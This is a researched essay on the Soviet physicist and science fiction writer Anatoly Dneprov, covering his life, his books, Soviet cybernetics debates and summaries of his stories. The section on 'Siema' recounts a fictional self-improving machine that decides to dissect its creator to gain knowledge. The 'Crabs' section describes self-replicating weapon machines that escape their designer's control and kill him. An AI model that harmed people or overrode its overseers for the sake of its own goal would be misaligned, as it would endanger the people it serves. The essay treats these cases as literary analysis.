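# Anatoly Dneprov (Anatoly Mitskevich): Soviet physicist and science fiction writer

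## His life and work outside fiction, 1919–1975

Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Petrovich Mitskevich (1919–1975), a Soviet physicist and military intelligence officer who began to publish science fiction in 1958. He wrote mostly short stories, many of them about computers, robots and whether machines can think. His best-known stories include "Crabs on the Island" (1958), about machines that build copies of themselves, and "The Game" (1961), in which a stadium full of mathematicians acts out the workings of a computer. Nearly every detail of his war service and later jobs comes from a single paragraph in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018), which introduces a translation of "The Game" on the website of the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies. That paragraph is the fullest account of his life in English, but its editors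 name no sources and say they have "very little information".

### The thaw and the return of cybernetics

Dneprov turned to fiction during the Khrushchev thaw, the loosening of Soviet censorship and cultural policy between Stalin's death in March 1953 and the mid-1960s. The name comes from a short novel that Ilya Ehrenburg published in 1954. The political turning point was Nikita Khrushchev's closed speech to the Communist Party congress in February 1956, in which he denounced Stalin's rule. Censors still read everything before it went to print, but they allowed a wider range of subjects, which helped science fiction a good deal. In Stalin's last years, critics had pressed science fiction writers to keep to the "near target", meaning inventions that Soviet industry might plausibly produce within a few years. By the late 1950s, after the launch of the first Sputnik in October 1957, a writer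 could set a story centuries ahead or ask what a machine might do once nobody controlled it.

That kind of question belonged to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In Soviet usage the word also covered computing. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, but its central idea goes back to a 1943 article he wrote with the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. They argued that an animal and a machine can pursue a goal in the same way, through negative feedback, in which the system compares the result of its last action with the goal and uses the difference to correct the next action. Ruiying Zhang explains in *Integrating Humans with Machines*, a study of cybernetics and Chinese science fiction, that scientists could therefore describe organisms and machines in similar terms and study both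 by the same methods. This conflicted with official Soviet philosophy, according to which human consciousness grows out of social life and labour.

Official Soviet policy was still hostile to cybernetics in 1954, when that year's edition of the *Brief Philosophical Dictionary* condemned it as a reactionary pseudoscience. The policy changed within about a year. In 1955 the Marxist philosopher Ernst Kolman defended the field in "What Is Cybernetics?", an article in *Voprosy Filosofii*, the country's main philosophy journal. The same issue carried a second favourable article, by the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov and the army engineer Anatoly Kitov.

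According to Zhang, the speed of the change made difficulties for translators in China, who had rendered "cybernetics" in the hostile dictionary as "brain mechanism theory". When the editors of a Chinese journal translated "What Is Cybernetics?", they consulted an official of the Party's propaganda department and settled on "theory of control". The new term suggested factory automation and avoided the comparison between brains and machines, which had caused the trouble. Soviet public displays, however, soon linked brains and machines openly. In 1958, the year of Dneprov's first stories, the Soviet pavilion at the Brussels world's fair gave live demonstrations of a "mind-controlled" artificial hand.

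Even after cybernetics was accepted as a field, speakers at a Moscow conference on its philosophical problems, held on 1 and 2 June 1962, disagreed over whether machines can think. According to the contemporary review that Zhang summarises, mathematicians and technologists tended to say yes, while people from the humanities and the natural sciences had more reservations. Supporters argued that anyone who accepts the analogy between what a machine does and what a person does has grounds for calling the machine conscious. Opponents replied that consciousness is a product of the social relations of labour, in which machines have no part, so matching human behaviour would not make a machine conscious. Neither side dominated, and a Soviet author of those years could argue either position in print. Dneprov had given the sceptical one to the professor in "The Game" a year before the conference.

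No account of his life links his interest in cybernetics to his military service, although Kitov and several other early Soviet advocates of the field worked for the military. He could have learned enough to write the stories from the popular-science press alone.

### From Yekaterinoslav to military intelligence

Dneprov was born in Yekaterinoslav, an industrial city on the Dnieper in Ukraine, on 17 November 1919, a date nobody disputes. Masaryk University's *Anatolij Dněprov*, an entry in a Czech database on animated film, takes the date from the encyclopedia of science fiction that Ondřej Neff and Jaroslav Olša published in 1995. The city became Dnepropetrovsk in 1926 and is now Dnipro, so accounts that give different names for his birthplace refer to the same place. His pen name almost certainly comes from the river, which is Dnepr in Russian.

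He studied in the physics faculty of Moscow State University. According to hardproblem.ru, he graduated in 1941, the year of the German invasion, and went straight to the war. EntityFacts' *Anatoly Dneprov* gives the same faculty, but it is copied from the open database Wikidata and adds little independent support. The sources don't cover the next two years. From 1943, according to hardproblem.ru, he worked in the Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU), the intelligence service of the Soviet General Staff.

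According to that account, he was next in Africa and Italy, then at the German surrender in Berlin, then in Manchuria for the Japanese collapse, all in about two and a half years. Such a career was possible for an officer who spoke foreign languages, because the service might lend him to one headquarters after another. How a physics graduate learned the languages is unexplained. The Red Army trained many military interpreters from 1942, and he could have taken such a course in the gap between 1941 and 1943, but this is only a guess. Russian-language web searches turn up no second source for any of the wartime episodes, so each can be judged only on its plausibility.

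The claim that Mitskevich served in Africa is the weakest. hardproblem.ru puts him in "Italy and Africa in the campaign against Rommel". Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, left the continent for good in March 1943, and the last Axis troops in Tunisia surrendered that May. An officer who joined military intelligence in 1943 could have seen only the last few months of the fighting, and even less of it while Rommel was in command. The Soviet Union also had no army there. If Mitskevich went at all, he went as an observer, a liaison officer or an interpreter among the western Allies, or under cover.

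A posting in Italy is easier to believe. Rommel commanded German forces in the north of the country for part of 1943, and in 1944 Soviet aircrews flew from Bari, in the south, to supply the Yugoslav partisans, so Soviet officers did have business there. Someone may have shortened an account of a Mediterranean posting to a phrase that mentioned Rommel. Without a document there is no way to tell, and the Rommel story as it stands does not deserve much confidence.

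The website hardproblem.ru describes Mitskevich as translator and assistant to Marshal Georgy Zhukov on 8 May 1945, when Zhukov presided over the German surrender at Karlshorst, in Berlin. This is plausible, since Mitskevich was a GRU officer who knew languages and the ceremony needed several interpreters. British, American, French and German representatives attended, and the instrument of surrender was in English, Russian and German. The website doesn't specify which language he translated or whether he worked directly with Zhukov or elsewhere at the ceremony. Its claim covers only that day, so it isn't evidence that he was Zhukov's regular interpreter. A mention in any of the ceremony's many memoirs or photographs would strengthen the claim considerably, but hardproblem.ru cites none.

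The Manchurian claim is the most plausible. The Soviet Union attacked the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force occupying Manchuria, on 9 August 1945, and within a few weeks Soviet troops were disarming hundreds of thousands of Japanese soldiers. An officer had ample time to travel east in the three months after the surrender in Berlin, as a large part of the Soviet army did that summer. According to hardproblem.ru, Mitskevich received the Order of the Patriotic War, Second Class, for his part in disarming "units and formations" of the Kwantung Army. That phrase is a stock formula of Soviet military prose, which suggests that the sentence derives, directly or indirectly, from an official paper, perhaps an award citation or a personnel file.

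The decoration is unremarkable, since Soviet officers received it in very large numbers. In 1985 the government awarded it again to nearly all surviving veterans, but Mitskevich had died ten years earlier, so any award to him would have been an original one, made for a particular deed. This is also the easiest of the war claims to test, because the Russian defence ministry has put a great many wartime award files online, and a citation normally gives the man's rank, his unit and what he did. Until somebody produces the file, the decoration and the service in Manchuria are credible but unconfirmed.

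### A degree, two institutes and a magazine

Mitskevich stayed in the armed forces for eleven years after the war and returned to physics during that time. According to hardproblem.ru, he became a "PhD in physics" in 1952. The Soviet Union awarded no degree of that name, so this probably means the candidate of sciences, the first Soviet research degree, which required a dissertation and a public defence and is usually translated as PhD. The higher degree, doctor of sciences, is much less likely because most holders earned it well into a research career, and Mitskevich was a serving officer of 32 who had lost years to the war. The account does not give the original Russian title, which would settle the question, the subject of the dissertation or the institution that accepted it.

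The record of his scientific work is just as bare. Hardproblem.ru, Masaryk University and EntityFacts list no physics papers under the name Mitskevich. This is weak evidence that he published none, because short biographies of novelists rarely list physics papers. His dissertation is the most promising lead, because Soviet candidates had to circulate a printed summary before the defence, and the major libraries kept copies. This did not apply to secret research, however, and his may well have been secret because he was an intelligence officer.

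His military career ended in 1956. The reason is unknown, but many officers left around that time, as Khrushchev announced deep cuts to the armed forces in 1955 and again in 1956. hardproblem.ru lists three later employers, apparently in chronological order. Mitskevich spent several years at a research institute, headed a department at the popular-science monthly *Tekhnika–Molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth"), and spent his last years at an institute for economics and international affairs. The site does not date these posts or name the first institute, so it is impossible to tell whether he was working at the research institute or the magazine when he wrote his early stories, the first of which came out two years after he left the army.

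Mitskevich's post at *Tekhnika–Molodezhi* is the one most obviously connected to his fiction. The magazine explained new science and engineering to young readers and printed science fiction alongside the articles. In 1957 it ran Ivan Yefremov's *Andromeda*, the most celebrated Soviet science fiction novel of the decade. Hardproblem.ru does not specify which department Mitskevich headed, so he may not have been a fiction editor.

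His last employer was almost certainly the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), the name EntityFacts gives. The Academy of Sciences set it up in 1956 to study the capitalist economies and world politics. It was an unusual place for a physicist to work, though less so for a former intelligence officer who knew foreign languages. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who had spied for Moscow and fled there in 1951, worked at IMEMO for many years.

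Larque Press (2018), in a note on a 1968 American magazine that printed "Crabs on the Island" under another title, calls Dneprov a "distinguished physicist" at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His post at IMEMO, which was an institute of the Academy, may explain this description. A reader who knew that he had trained as a physicist and worked for the Academy could easily have assumed that he was a research physicist. The unnamed institute of the late 1950s may also have belonged to the Academy, which would make the description more accurate, but no discovery, prize or publication supports the word "distinguished".

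Dneprov can accurately be described simply as a physicist, and writers already called him one during his lifetime. In the preface to *Factorul timp* (1962), a Romanian booklet of four Dneprov stories, A. Rogoz introduced him as "De profesie fizician" (a physicist by profession) and added that he did not shrink from subjects outside his own specialism. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem also called him a physicist in 1964. Rogoz described the palaeontologist Yefremov as a renowned scientist, but praised Dneprov for the boldness of his imagination. If Dneprov had had a comparable reputation in physics, a preface written to recommend him would probably have mentioned it.

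The title story of that booklet gives some idea of how he handled science outside his own field. An elderly academician explains to a reporter why chemists cannot hope to build a living protein piece by piece. His example is lactoglobulin, a milk protein with a molecular weight of about 40,000. Amino acids weigh roughly 100 each, so the molecule contains about 400 of them, and he says the number of possible arrangements has about a thousand digits. His starting figures are reasonable and the argument is correct in outline, but that number is too large. With twenty kinds of amino acid and 400 places to fill, there are 20 to the power of 400 arrangements, a number of about 520 digits. The academician then describes a real and fairly recent experiment in which a chemist passed sparks through water vapour, methane and ammonia and found amino acids in the residue. Dneprov evidently followed scientific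 news closely and could reason about it, as one might expect of either a physicist or a popular-science magazine's staff.

Other descriptions of Dneprov's occupation have less support. Some reference works list him as a cyberneticist, but none of his reported posts was in cybernetics. The label most likely comes from the subject of his stories. Progress Publishers, the Moscow house that issued Soviet books in foreign languages, advertised cybernetics as his favourite subject, but this referred to his fiction. Boing Boing's *Some free short stories from Soviet-era science fiction author Anatoly Dneprov* (2018) describes him as a science teacher. The list of his jobs on hardproblem.ru includes no teaching, and a casual recommendation on a blog is not enough evidence that he taught.

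He died in Moscow in October 1975, at the age of 55. EntityFacts gives the date as 11 October, while Masaryk University gives 7 October, citing specific pages of Neff and Olša's encyclopedia. 7 October is better supported because it comes from a printed reference work by two specialists, whereas 11 October can be traced only to a database that anybody can edit.

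## From magazine stories to books, 1958–1972

Dneprov began publishing in popular-science magazines, which ran fiction alongside their articles and welcomed contributors who knew some science. His earliest known story, "Shipwreck", filled five pages of the May 1958 issue of *Znanie–Sila* ("Knowledge is Power"), a Moscow monthly. Other newcomers started the same way, including the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, who had debuted in *Tekhnika–Molodezhi* that January and later became the most famous Soviet science fiction writers. Boris was an astronomer and Arkady had been a military interpreter of Japanese, so Dneprov's background was less unusual for a new writer than it looks.

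A magazine story could be followed by a book within a few years. Valentina Zhuravleva's "The Man Who Created Atlantis" first appeared in *Znanie–Sila* in December 1959 (it is reprinted with the original magazine illustrations in *Советская фантастика*, 2021). Detgiz, the state children's publisher, then announced a collection named after the story for 1963, promising new work as well as stories already published in magazines. This had a clear advantage for a cautious publisher, since a magazine's editors and censors had already approved much of the text.

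"Shipwreck" is a cheerful story about a trip to the Moon. The Bulgarian translation, *Корабокрушение*, opens with two men eating crayfish, drinking beer and interrupting each other's account of the flight. One is Kostya Kruglov, a tall, skinny blond and famous interplanetary ace. The narrator mentions the "historic" date of the first Sputnik launch. In the preface to Dneprov's *Factorul timp*, Rogoz dates the writing of "Shipwreck" to 1958. If so, Dneprov wrote it in the first few months of that year, since it appeared in the May issue. The opening gives no hint of the machines for which readers remember him, but "Crabs on the Island" followed in the same magazine that November.

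His busiest year in the magazines was 1961. *Znanie–Sila* printed "The World in Which I Disappeared" in February and "The Game" in May, and *Nauka i Zhizn* ("Science and Life") ran "The Purple Mummy" in two parts in July and August. "The Formula for Immortality" came out in *Znanie–Sila* in September 1962. Most of his magazine stories were very short. "The Game" took three pages and "Crabs on the Island" five, which left room for one idea, a demonstration of it and a surprise ending. "The Purple Mummy", at thirteen pages, was unusually long.

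His publishers advertised his training in physics. In the early 1960s, the Moscow anthology *Destination: Amaltheia* included his story *The Maxwell Equations* in English, with a note calling him a "distinguished physicist". Larque Press later repeated the phrase.

### Six collections

Molodaya Gvardiya ("Young Guard"), the publishing house of the Communist youth league, issued four of his six collections.

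| Year | Collection | Publisher | Pages | Earliest listed printing of the title story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | *The Maxwell Equations* | Molodaya Gvardiya | 128 | The collection itself |
| 1962 | *The World in Which I Disappeared* | Molodaya Gvardiya | 104 | *Znanie–Sila*, February 1961 |
| 1963 | *The Formula for Immortality* | Molodaya Gvardiya | 160 | *Znanie–Sila*, September 1962 |
| 1965 | *The Purple Mummy* | Detskaya Literatura | 286 | *Nauka i Zhizn*, July–August 1961 |
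| 1971 | *Prophets* | Znanie | 304 | *Tekhnika–Molodezhi*, January 1970 |
| 1972 | *The Formula for Immortality*, enlarged | Molodaya Gvardiya | 400 | *Znanie–Sila*, September 1962 |

The first three books together come to fewer than 400 pages. *The Purple Mummy* was more substantial and appeared in a series of adventure and science fiction from Detskaya Literatura ("Children's Literature"), as Detgiz was by then called. Author Wars' *Электронный молот*, an online catalogue entry, records it as a hardback priced at 68 kopecks and lists the 1960 story "Electronic Hammer" among its contents. The average Soviet wage in 1965 was a little under 100 roubles a month, so the book cost less than one per cent of a month's pay.

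Bibliographies record the dates and page counts of Dneprov's books better than their contents, but they show that *Prophets* was the only one of the six to combine fiction with articles. That mix suited its publisher, which belonged to the society that organised popular lectures on science. The 1972 *Formula for Immortality* has the same title as the 1963 book but is two and a half times as long, so most of it must be additional material. Molodaya Gvardiya published it in its Library of Soviet Science Fiction, and it looks like a selection from his whole career.

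The catalogue entries give no print runs for these books, but other titles from Molodaya Gvardiya offer a rough comparison. Author Wars gives 165,000 copies for the first printing of Yefremov's *Andromeda* in 1958 and 65,000 for a science fiction anthology of 1966. *Andromeda* was an exceptional success, so the anthology is the better guide to what a collection of short stories might sell. A run in the tens of thousands is a reasonable guess for Dneprov.

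His output declined after the early 1960s. He published four collections between 1960 and 1965, but not another until 1971. "When Questions Are Asked" appeared in Molodaya Gvardiya's science fiction anthology for 1963, and his next story with a firm date is "Prophets", from January 1970. Lists of his stories are selective and may omit minor ones from those years, but an overlooked collection is less likely.

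Politics may have played a part. In March 1966 the Communist Party's propaganda department complained to the leadership about ideological faults in recent science fiction, and publishers became more careful. But no evidence connects the complaint with Dneprov, and two state publishers issued large collections of his work in the early 1970s. He may simply have been busy at one of his institutes, or short of ideas.

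### Four title stories

The narrator of "The Maxwell Equations" is Professor Rauch, a physicist in a small town. Rauch is studying how radio waves travel through an uneven medium, and has simplified Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electric and magnetic fields, enough for a computer to handle. The Computer Centre in the capital is fully occupied with military problems. Then a local firm, Kraftstudt & Company, advertises calculations of every kind. The firm has no telephone and shares a building with the lunatic asylum. It charges 400 marks in cash for an answer by noon the next day.

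Rauch expects columns of numbers. What arrives is a photocopied manuscript with an exact solution, worked out by hand with the help of topology, number theory and mathematical logic. This is a fair clue. A computer of 1960 would normally have returned approximate values at chosen points, whereas an exact solution of this kind needed a mathematician. Kraftstudt's computers are in fact people, whom the firm keeps behind the asylum walls. (The English version has Rauch admire the theory of functions of a "complex alternating current". This must be the translator's slip for "complex variable", since Russian uses the same adjective for "variable" and "alternating", and it should not count against the author's mathematics.)

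The scientific premise is that sensations, and the self they make up, are only electrochemical impulses that travel from the sense organs to the brain and on to the muscles. If so, someone who can impose impulses from outside can control the person. Kraftstudt's staff expose their captives to an electromagnetic field and choose its frequency to produce the mental state they want, including one in which a person calculates extremely fast. Nerve signals are in fact electrochemical, and doctors have used magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain through the skull since the 1980s, but no known frequency gives a person mathematical talent.

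Kraftstudt, a war criminal who sells the work of his prisoners, is clearly the one who misuses the discovery. Rauch first comes to him as a customer and ends up among the prisoners. A commenter on Boing Boing thought the villain, the moody assistant and the thin pale girl would be clichés within another decade, but here they still "happily play their roles".

"The World in Which I Disappeared" is a satire on economics. Its narrator has killed himself, and an experimenter acquires the body, revives him and puts him to work inside an electronic model of a capitalist economy. The premise is that a machine can reproduce the flow of wages, goods and profits closely enough for its operator to find settings that prevent slumps. The operator treats the man inside as another component to adjust. The story was topical in Moscow, where Kitov had proposed in 1959 that a national computer network help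 run the Soviet economy. Dneprov applied the idea to capitalism, where a Soviet author could safely let the experiment go wrong.

"The Formula for Immortality" takes from genetics the idea that heredity is a chemical text, and supposes that a chemist who can write this text can make a human being. The young narrator discovers that he owes his existence to such work. The misuse of science is more intimate than Kraftstudt's, because scientists have created people as experiments and kept the truth from them. Dneprov took up the subject quickly. The American biochemist Marshall Nirenberg announced the first deciphered "word" of the genetic code at a congress in Moscow in August 1961, and the story was in print thirteen months later. The choice was also bolder than it now appears, because Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who rejected modern genetics, still had Khrushchev's support, and Soviet biologists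 could not yet teach the subject freely. A physicist writing fiction for a popular magazine had rather more freedom to write about it.

"The Purple Mummy" takes place in a future Moscow and has no villain. Its most striking invention is a machine that copies distant objects. In the demonstration, ultrasonic needles scan the surface of an original in Rome. At the receiving end, a second set of needles moves in step with the first and presses out short spurts of hot plastic, which cold air hardens, building the copy drop by drop. Levers change the scale. The plastic starts out colourless, and the machine adds dyes according to colour measurements sent with the other data.

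This is close to the kind of 3D printing in which a nozzle lays down melted plastic, a method that the American engineer Scott Crump patented around 1990. Dneprov's machine builds continuously from a live scan, whereas a modern printer works from a stored file, but both separate the information from the material. The plot depends on that separation, because it lets a sender whom nobody could ever visit deliver an object by transmitting only information. Scientists have built the mummy, a copy of a woman, from a signal received from space, and a provincial museum director is astonished that it looks like his wife. The explanation is an anti-universe that mirrors our own. The contact brings medical and other knowledge, and Boing Boing admired how Dneprov coherently combined so many large ideas in a few pages.

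### Discoveries in the wrong hands

A common summary of Dneprov's fiction, that discoveries do harm in bad or irresponsible hands, fits some of his stories better than others. It fits "The Maxwell Equations" almost perfectly, although the method Kraftstudt's firm uses was a means of controlling people from the start, not a harmless invention stolen from somebody else. It fits "The Formula for Immortality" if irresponsible hands include those of capable scientists who never ask what they owe to the people they make. It fits "The World in Which I Disappeared" less well, because the experimenter's goal of perfecting an economy that has no use for people except as workers and customers is as much at fault as the experimenter. It does not fit "The Purple Mummy" at all.

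The setting predicts the outcome better than the scientist's character does. The three stories in which people come to harm take place in the capitalist West or a model of it, while the one set in communist Moscow ends well. This pattern follows the orthodox Soviet view that science is neutral and capitalism perverts it. Kraftstudt was a particularly safe villain in 1960, when Soviet and East German newspapers were campaigning against former Nazis in West German public life. Other authors used the same convention. The Detgiz announcement for 1963 includes Ariadna Gromova's *Duel with Oneself*, about strange events in the laboratory of a Professor Laurent, with a background of neurophysiology, biochemistry and cybernetics.

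A foreign setting also let Dneprov write about things that were awkward to discuss at home. Rauch complains that military work has taken over the Computer Centre, where nobody cares about a provincial physicist. Many Soviet physicists would have recognised the complaint, because the country had few computers and the armed forces had priority in using them. In *Петнистия Боб*, the Bulgarian text of a story about a man called Spotted Bob, the characters look across a sandy plain at a barbed-wire fence, with a sentry at the gate and a narrow concrete path running towards the horizon. The distances are in miles and feet, so the scene is apparently American, but the Soviet Union also had closed sites, which its writers could not describe.

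The locked building full of mathematicians is an even closer parallel. Under Stalin the secret police had run prison institutes, known as *sharashkas*, where arrested scientists and engineers did research under guard. Some adult readers in 1960 had worked in them. No statement by Dneprov shows that he had the *sharashkas* in mind, and as a former intelligence officer he may well have meant only to attack West Germany. The setting would have protected him in either case, because a censor who objected to the resemblance would have had to point it out.

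Dneprov could also use a foreign villain to present a theory without being held responsible for it. The claim that the self is nothing but impulses was close to what the bolder Soviet supporters of cybernetics believed. In "The Maxwell Equations" a criminal enterprise works from this theory, so a hostile reader could take the story as a warning against it. But in the story the theory is correct and Kraftstudt's machines work.

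## What his stories say about machines that evolve and think

Dneprov had already used the theory behind Kraftstudt's machines, that sensations are electrical impulses, in "Siema" (1958), where an engineer relies on it to build a mind. The engineer tells his story to a writer he meets on a night train, starting with language. He says that words are signals, which can be coded as zeros and ones, and that nerves code signals the same way, so a poem reaches the reader's brain in that form. This is roughly right, since a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, but nerves also convey a good deal by how often they fire.

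### "Siema": a machine that improves itself

The name stands for "self-improving electronic machine". According to Zhang, the Russian title was "Suema", and R. Prokofieva's 1961 English translation changed it to "Siema", which fits the initials of the English phrase. Her translation reached American readers in *More Soviet Science Fiction* (1962), an anthology by Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues with an introduction by Isaac Asimov.

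The engineer used to design translation machines. Then an old war injury began to affect his memory, and one day he could not think of the word for a pencil. His doctor compared the nervous system to a radio with damaged wiring and lent him the lectures of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist who studied conditioned reflexes. The engineer decided to copy the structure of the brain.

Siema's memory is a glass sphere one metre across, coated on the inside with iron oxide. Needles mark the coating with magnetised dots, up to fifty to the square micron. At that density the sphere would hold about 157 trillion dots, or 20 terabytes, enough for the text of millions of books. Siema later complains that it has almost run out of room, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless sights and sounds take up most of the space.

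The engineer teaches Siema to speak as one teaches a child, by telling it to repeat words. It also learns to read aloud, seeing the text through a lens and a television tube. From each new text it stores only the words, facts and logical patterns it does not already have. It answers questions by assembling words from different parts of its memory, and a separate circuit releases an answer only if it has no logical faults. As Siema develops, tens of thousands of spare circuits switch on automatically. Dneprov does not explain how an unused circuit acquires a useful function, which is the hard part of building such a machine.

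Siema first shows self-awareness when it calls its maker rude for addressing it familiarly. It says that nobody has introduced them and that it is a lady, which it infers from its name and the pitch of its voice. When he tells it that it is a machine, it answers, "And you? Are you not a machine?" He replies that people gain knowledge from contact with nature, while a machine can only use what people give it. Siema points out that he gave it nothing to touch the world with, and that with arms and wheels it could do its own experiments. He has no answer, so he builds the arms and wheels, along with a movable eye that also works as a microscope.

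When Siema gets its new body, it first raises its hands to its eye and studies them. Then it looks at the engineer and is surprised, because it had imagined him made of transistors and wires. He objects that a machine cannot feel, think or imagine anything. Siema answers with definitions that a machine can satisfy. It says that to feel is to receive signals and react to them, and to think is to put coded words in logical order without speaking them. These definitions leave out what it is like to feel something, so they do not settle whether Siema is conscious, though in the story it clearly reasons.

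Siema tries to dissect its maker because of the work he gave it on their paper about electronic models of the human nervous system. Siema thinks its maker's draft is rubbish and says the textbooks never explain how the parts of the nervous system communicate. It starts to examine him while he sleeps. One night it wakes him, holding the scalpel it normally uses to sharpen pencils, and tells him he will have a few unpleasant hours and then die. It has saved the last free space in its memory for the results. It has also concluded, from the temperature of his head, that he has an incurable disease and will soon be no use to anyone.

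Siema bears him no grudge. When he fights back, it is amazed that he would destroy something so useful to mankind. Earlier it had asked him what love, fear and pain were. He said a machine could not have such emotions, and it replied that he must have overlooked something in the design.

He survives because Siema cannot bend down to reach him on the floor, and he smashes its glass head with the end of his bed. His listener on the train suggests that Siema was like a car without brakes. The engineer is delighted, because Pavlov had taught that two opposed processes, excitation and inhibition, regulate the nervous system, and the engineer had left out inhibition. He rushes off in his pyjamas to build a safe version, and the narrator thinks this splendid. In his introduction, Asimov noted that Dneprov had kept the Frankenstein plot but dropped its usual moral, that people should not meddle with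 the creation of life. In Dneprov's version, Asimov wrote, "the designer must simply improve the design."

The diagnosis is only half convincing. Siema acted on reasons, not blind impulse, and the reasons were rather good if the only aim is knowledge. A brake would therefore have to stop it even when it could win the argument, and somebody would have to decide in advance what the brake should forbid. It is also possible that none of it happened, since the engineer is the only witness, he has a head injury, and the conductor calls him a crackpot.

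### "Crabs on the Island": evolution as a weapons programme

The danger in "Crabs on the Island" (1958) comes from machines that copy themselves but do not think. Cookling, a military engineer, lands on a small equatorial island with ten crates and a lieutenant, Bud, who narrates. In the English version, Cookling says they have come "to test Darwin's theory." The two men spend three days placing heaps of iron, copper and zinc around the island. The last crate contains a metal crab with a mirror on its back.

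The full Bulgarian translation, *Раци плъзват из острова* (1985), describes how the crab works. The mirror and a silicon battery turn sunlight into electricity and charge an accumulator, so the crab can also work at night. It cuts up metal with an electric arc, makes parts inside its mouth and assembles them on a platform under its body. Sand supplies the silicon. There are two crabs by the next morning and eight by evening. "It was born during the night!" Cookling shouts about the second crab, in the 1968 magazine translation that Larque Press quotes.

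Cookling expects 64 crabs the next day, 512 the day after, and more than ten million in ten days. The population grows eightfold each day, doubling every eight hours, so there are 8ⁿ crabs after *n* days. Each weighs about three kilograms.

| Days after the first crab | Crabs | Metal needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 kg |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 tonnes |
| 8 | 16.8 million | 50,000 tonnes |
| 10 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 million tonnes |
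| 13 | 550 billion | 1.6 billion tonnes |

The crabs would therefore pass ten million on the eighth day, and by the tenth they would number about a hundred times Cookling's figure. His estimate of 30,000 tonnes of metal is right for ten million crabs, so his mistake was in counting the days. He also says the crabs would use up all the metal on Earth within a month. At this rate, in under two weeks they would weigh several times the world's annual steel output in the 1950s. Real machines would slow down long before that, because each would have to walk to fresh metal.

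This growth interests the Admiralty. Cookling wants to release the crabs secretly in enemy territory, where they would eat the tanks, guns, aircraft and machinery. He hopes to develop a faster and tougher model that could strip a country of its metal in two or three days. Bud asks what will happen when the crabs crawl home. Cookling replies that a code could stop them, but he never uses one when they turn on him, so he has evidently not built one in.

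Cookling expects the better model to arise from copying errors rather than from his own design. Each crab checks its copy against its own body, not against the first crab, so small errors accumulate over the generations. Bud objects that a badly copied crab will be unable to copy itself. Cookling agrees and is pleased, because other crabs will cut up the failures for parts and the errors that happen to help will spread.

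The idea is sound, because inheritance, variation and competition for something scarce are enough for natural selection. But the inheritance is odd, because a crab that copies its own body would also copy its dents, while an animal passes on its genes and not its scars. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out a theory of self-replicating machines in the late 1940s, gave his machine a separate set of instructions to copy, much as a cell copies its DNA. Evolution in the story is also impossibly fast. On the night after the first fight, Bud hits a crab and gets a shock from its electrified shell. The crabs have had fewer than twenty generations by then, far too few for random mistakes to produce a new defence.

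That first fight, on the fifth day, is over a piece of zinc. The winner takes the loser apart and builds a new crab from the pieces within minutes. Once the crabs have eaten all the loose metal, Cookling throws them four bars of cobalt, which removes whatever had kept them from attacking one another. At first the battle favours small, fast crabs with large mirrors and no accumulators. When the shadows reach these crabs at sunset, they stop moving, and slow giants nearly half the height of a man eat them one by one. Cookling scowls because giants are no use for sabotage behind enemy lines.

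Selection worked as Cookling said it would. It favoured the crabs that won fights on a small island where other crabs were the only metal left, but the Admiralty needed something different. An enemy country full of unguarded metal might have favoured quick crabs. Cookling made matters worse by using the cobalt to start the fighting that rewarded size.

The remaining crabs discover another source of metal in Cookling's false teeth and chase him into the sea. Later a crab taller than Bud lifts Cookling to its mouth, and an electric spark kills him. While Bud waits for the ship, he reflects that people could use the same machine to mine metal if they directed its evolution properly. As in "Siema", the fault lies in the design and the purpose, and the narrator would be willing to try again.

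### "The Game": a computer made of mathematicians

In "The Game" (1961) people do the work of the machine's parts. Fourteen hundred delegates to a congress of young mathematicians sit in rows on the grass of Lenin Stadium. In the translation on hardproblem.ru, Professor Zarubin gives them rules for handling binary numbers without explaining their purpose. Most of them add their own number to the one they hear, and the result determines which neighbour they pass it to. The narrator sits between two teams and must drop every digit after the first four. He hears 111010 and passes on 1110. He would have passed on the same digits for 111001, and he has no idea what the difference would have meant.

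By the third hour the narrator has handled at least seventy numbers. If that was typical, the whole stadium handled about 100,000 in the session. The Ural-1, a Soviet computer of the late 1950s, did about a hundred operations a second. Each operation involved many such steps, so it would have done the same work in minutes. Near the end, a student from Saratov feels dizzy and walks out, and the narrator has to give her numbers to the man on her left.

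The next day the congress debates whether mathematical machines can think. Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they did at the stadium, and then whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells the delegates that they translated it into Russian. In English, their translation reads "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should be "effort", and the narrator realises that the student from Saratov spoiled it. The delegates had acted as the parts of a Ural computer, with Zarubin's program in the Georgian delegation, the dictionary in the Russian one and the grammar rules in the Ukrainian one.

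From this he argues that machines cannot think. The argument needs five steps, and he leaves the third unstated.

1. The delegates did everything that an Ural does when it translates a sentence.
2. None of them understood the sentence or knew that they were translating.
3. If no part of a system understands what the system is doing, the system does not understand it either.
4. The stadium therefore translated the sentence without understanding it.
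5. A computer does the same work with valves and magnets, which nobody believes can think, so it does not think either.

Anton Golovin, the narrator's roommate and a cybernetics enthusiast, objects to the third step. He says that no single neuron has thoughts, yet many neurons together produce them. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that no one there knew about, like something out of Hegel. Golovin sits down, and the professor leaves to long applause.

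Golovin gave up too easily. He doesn't have to believe in thoughts that float in the air. The stadium as a whole did the translation, though no single delegate did, and explaining that doesn't require anything floating in the air either. Zarubin's third step would also imply that he doesn't understand Portuguese himself, since no neuron in his head understands it.

Zarubin also claims that thinking is "a higher form of motion of living matter", a formula from Soviet philosophy. If thought belongs to living matter by definition, then machines cannot think, and the stadium experiment is not needed to prove it. The experiment does refute a delegate who protests that nobody can carry out a task without understanding it, since all 1,400 delegates had just done so.

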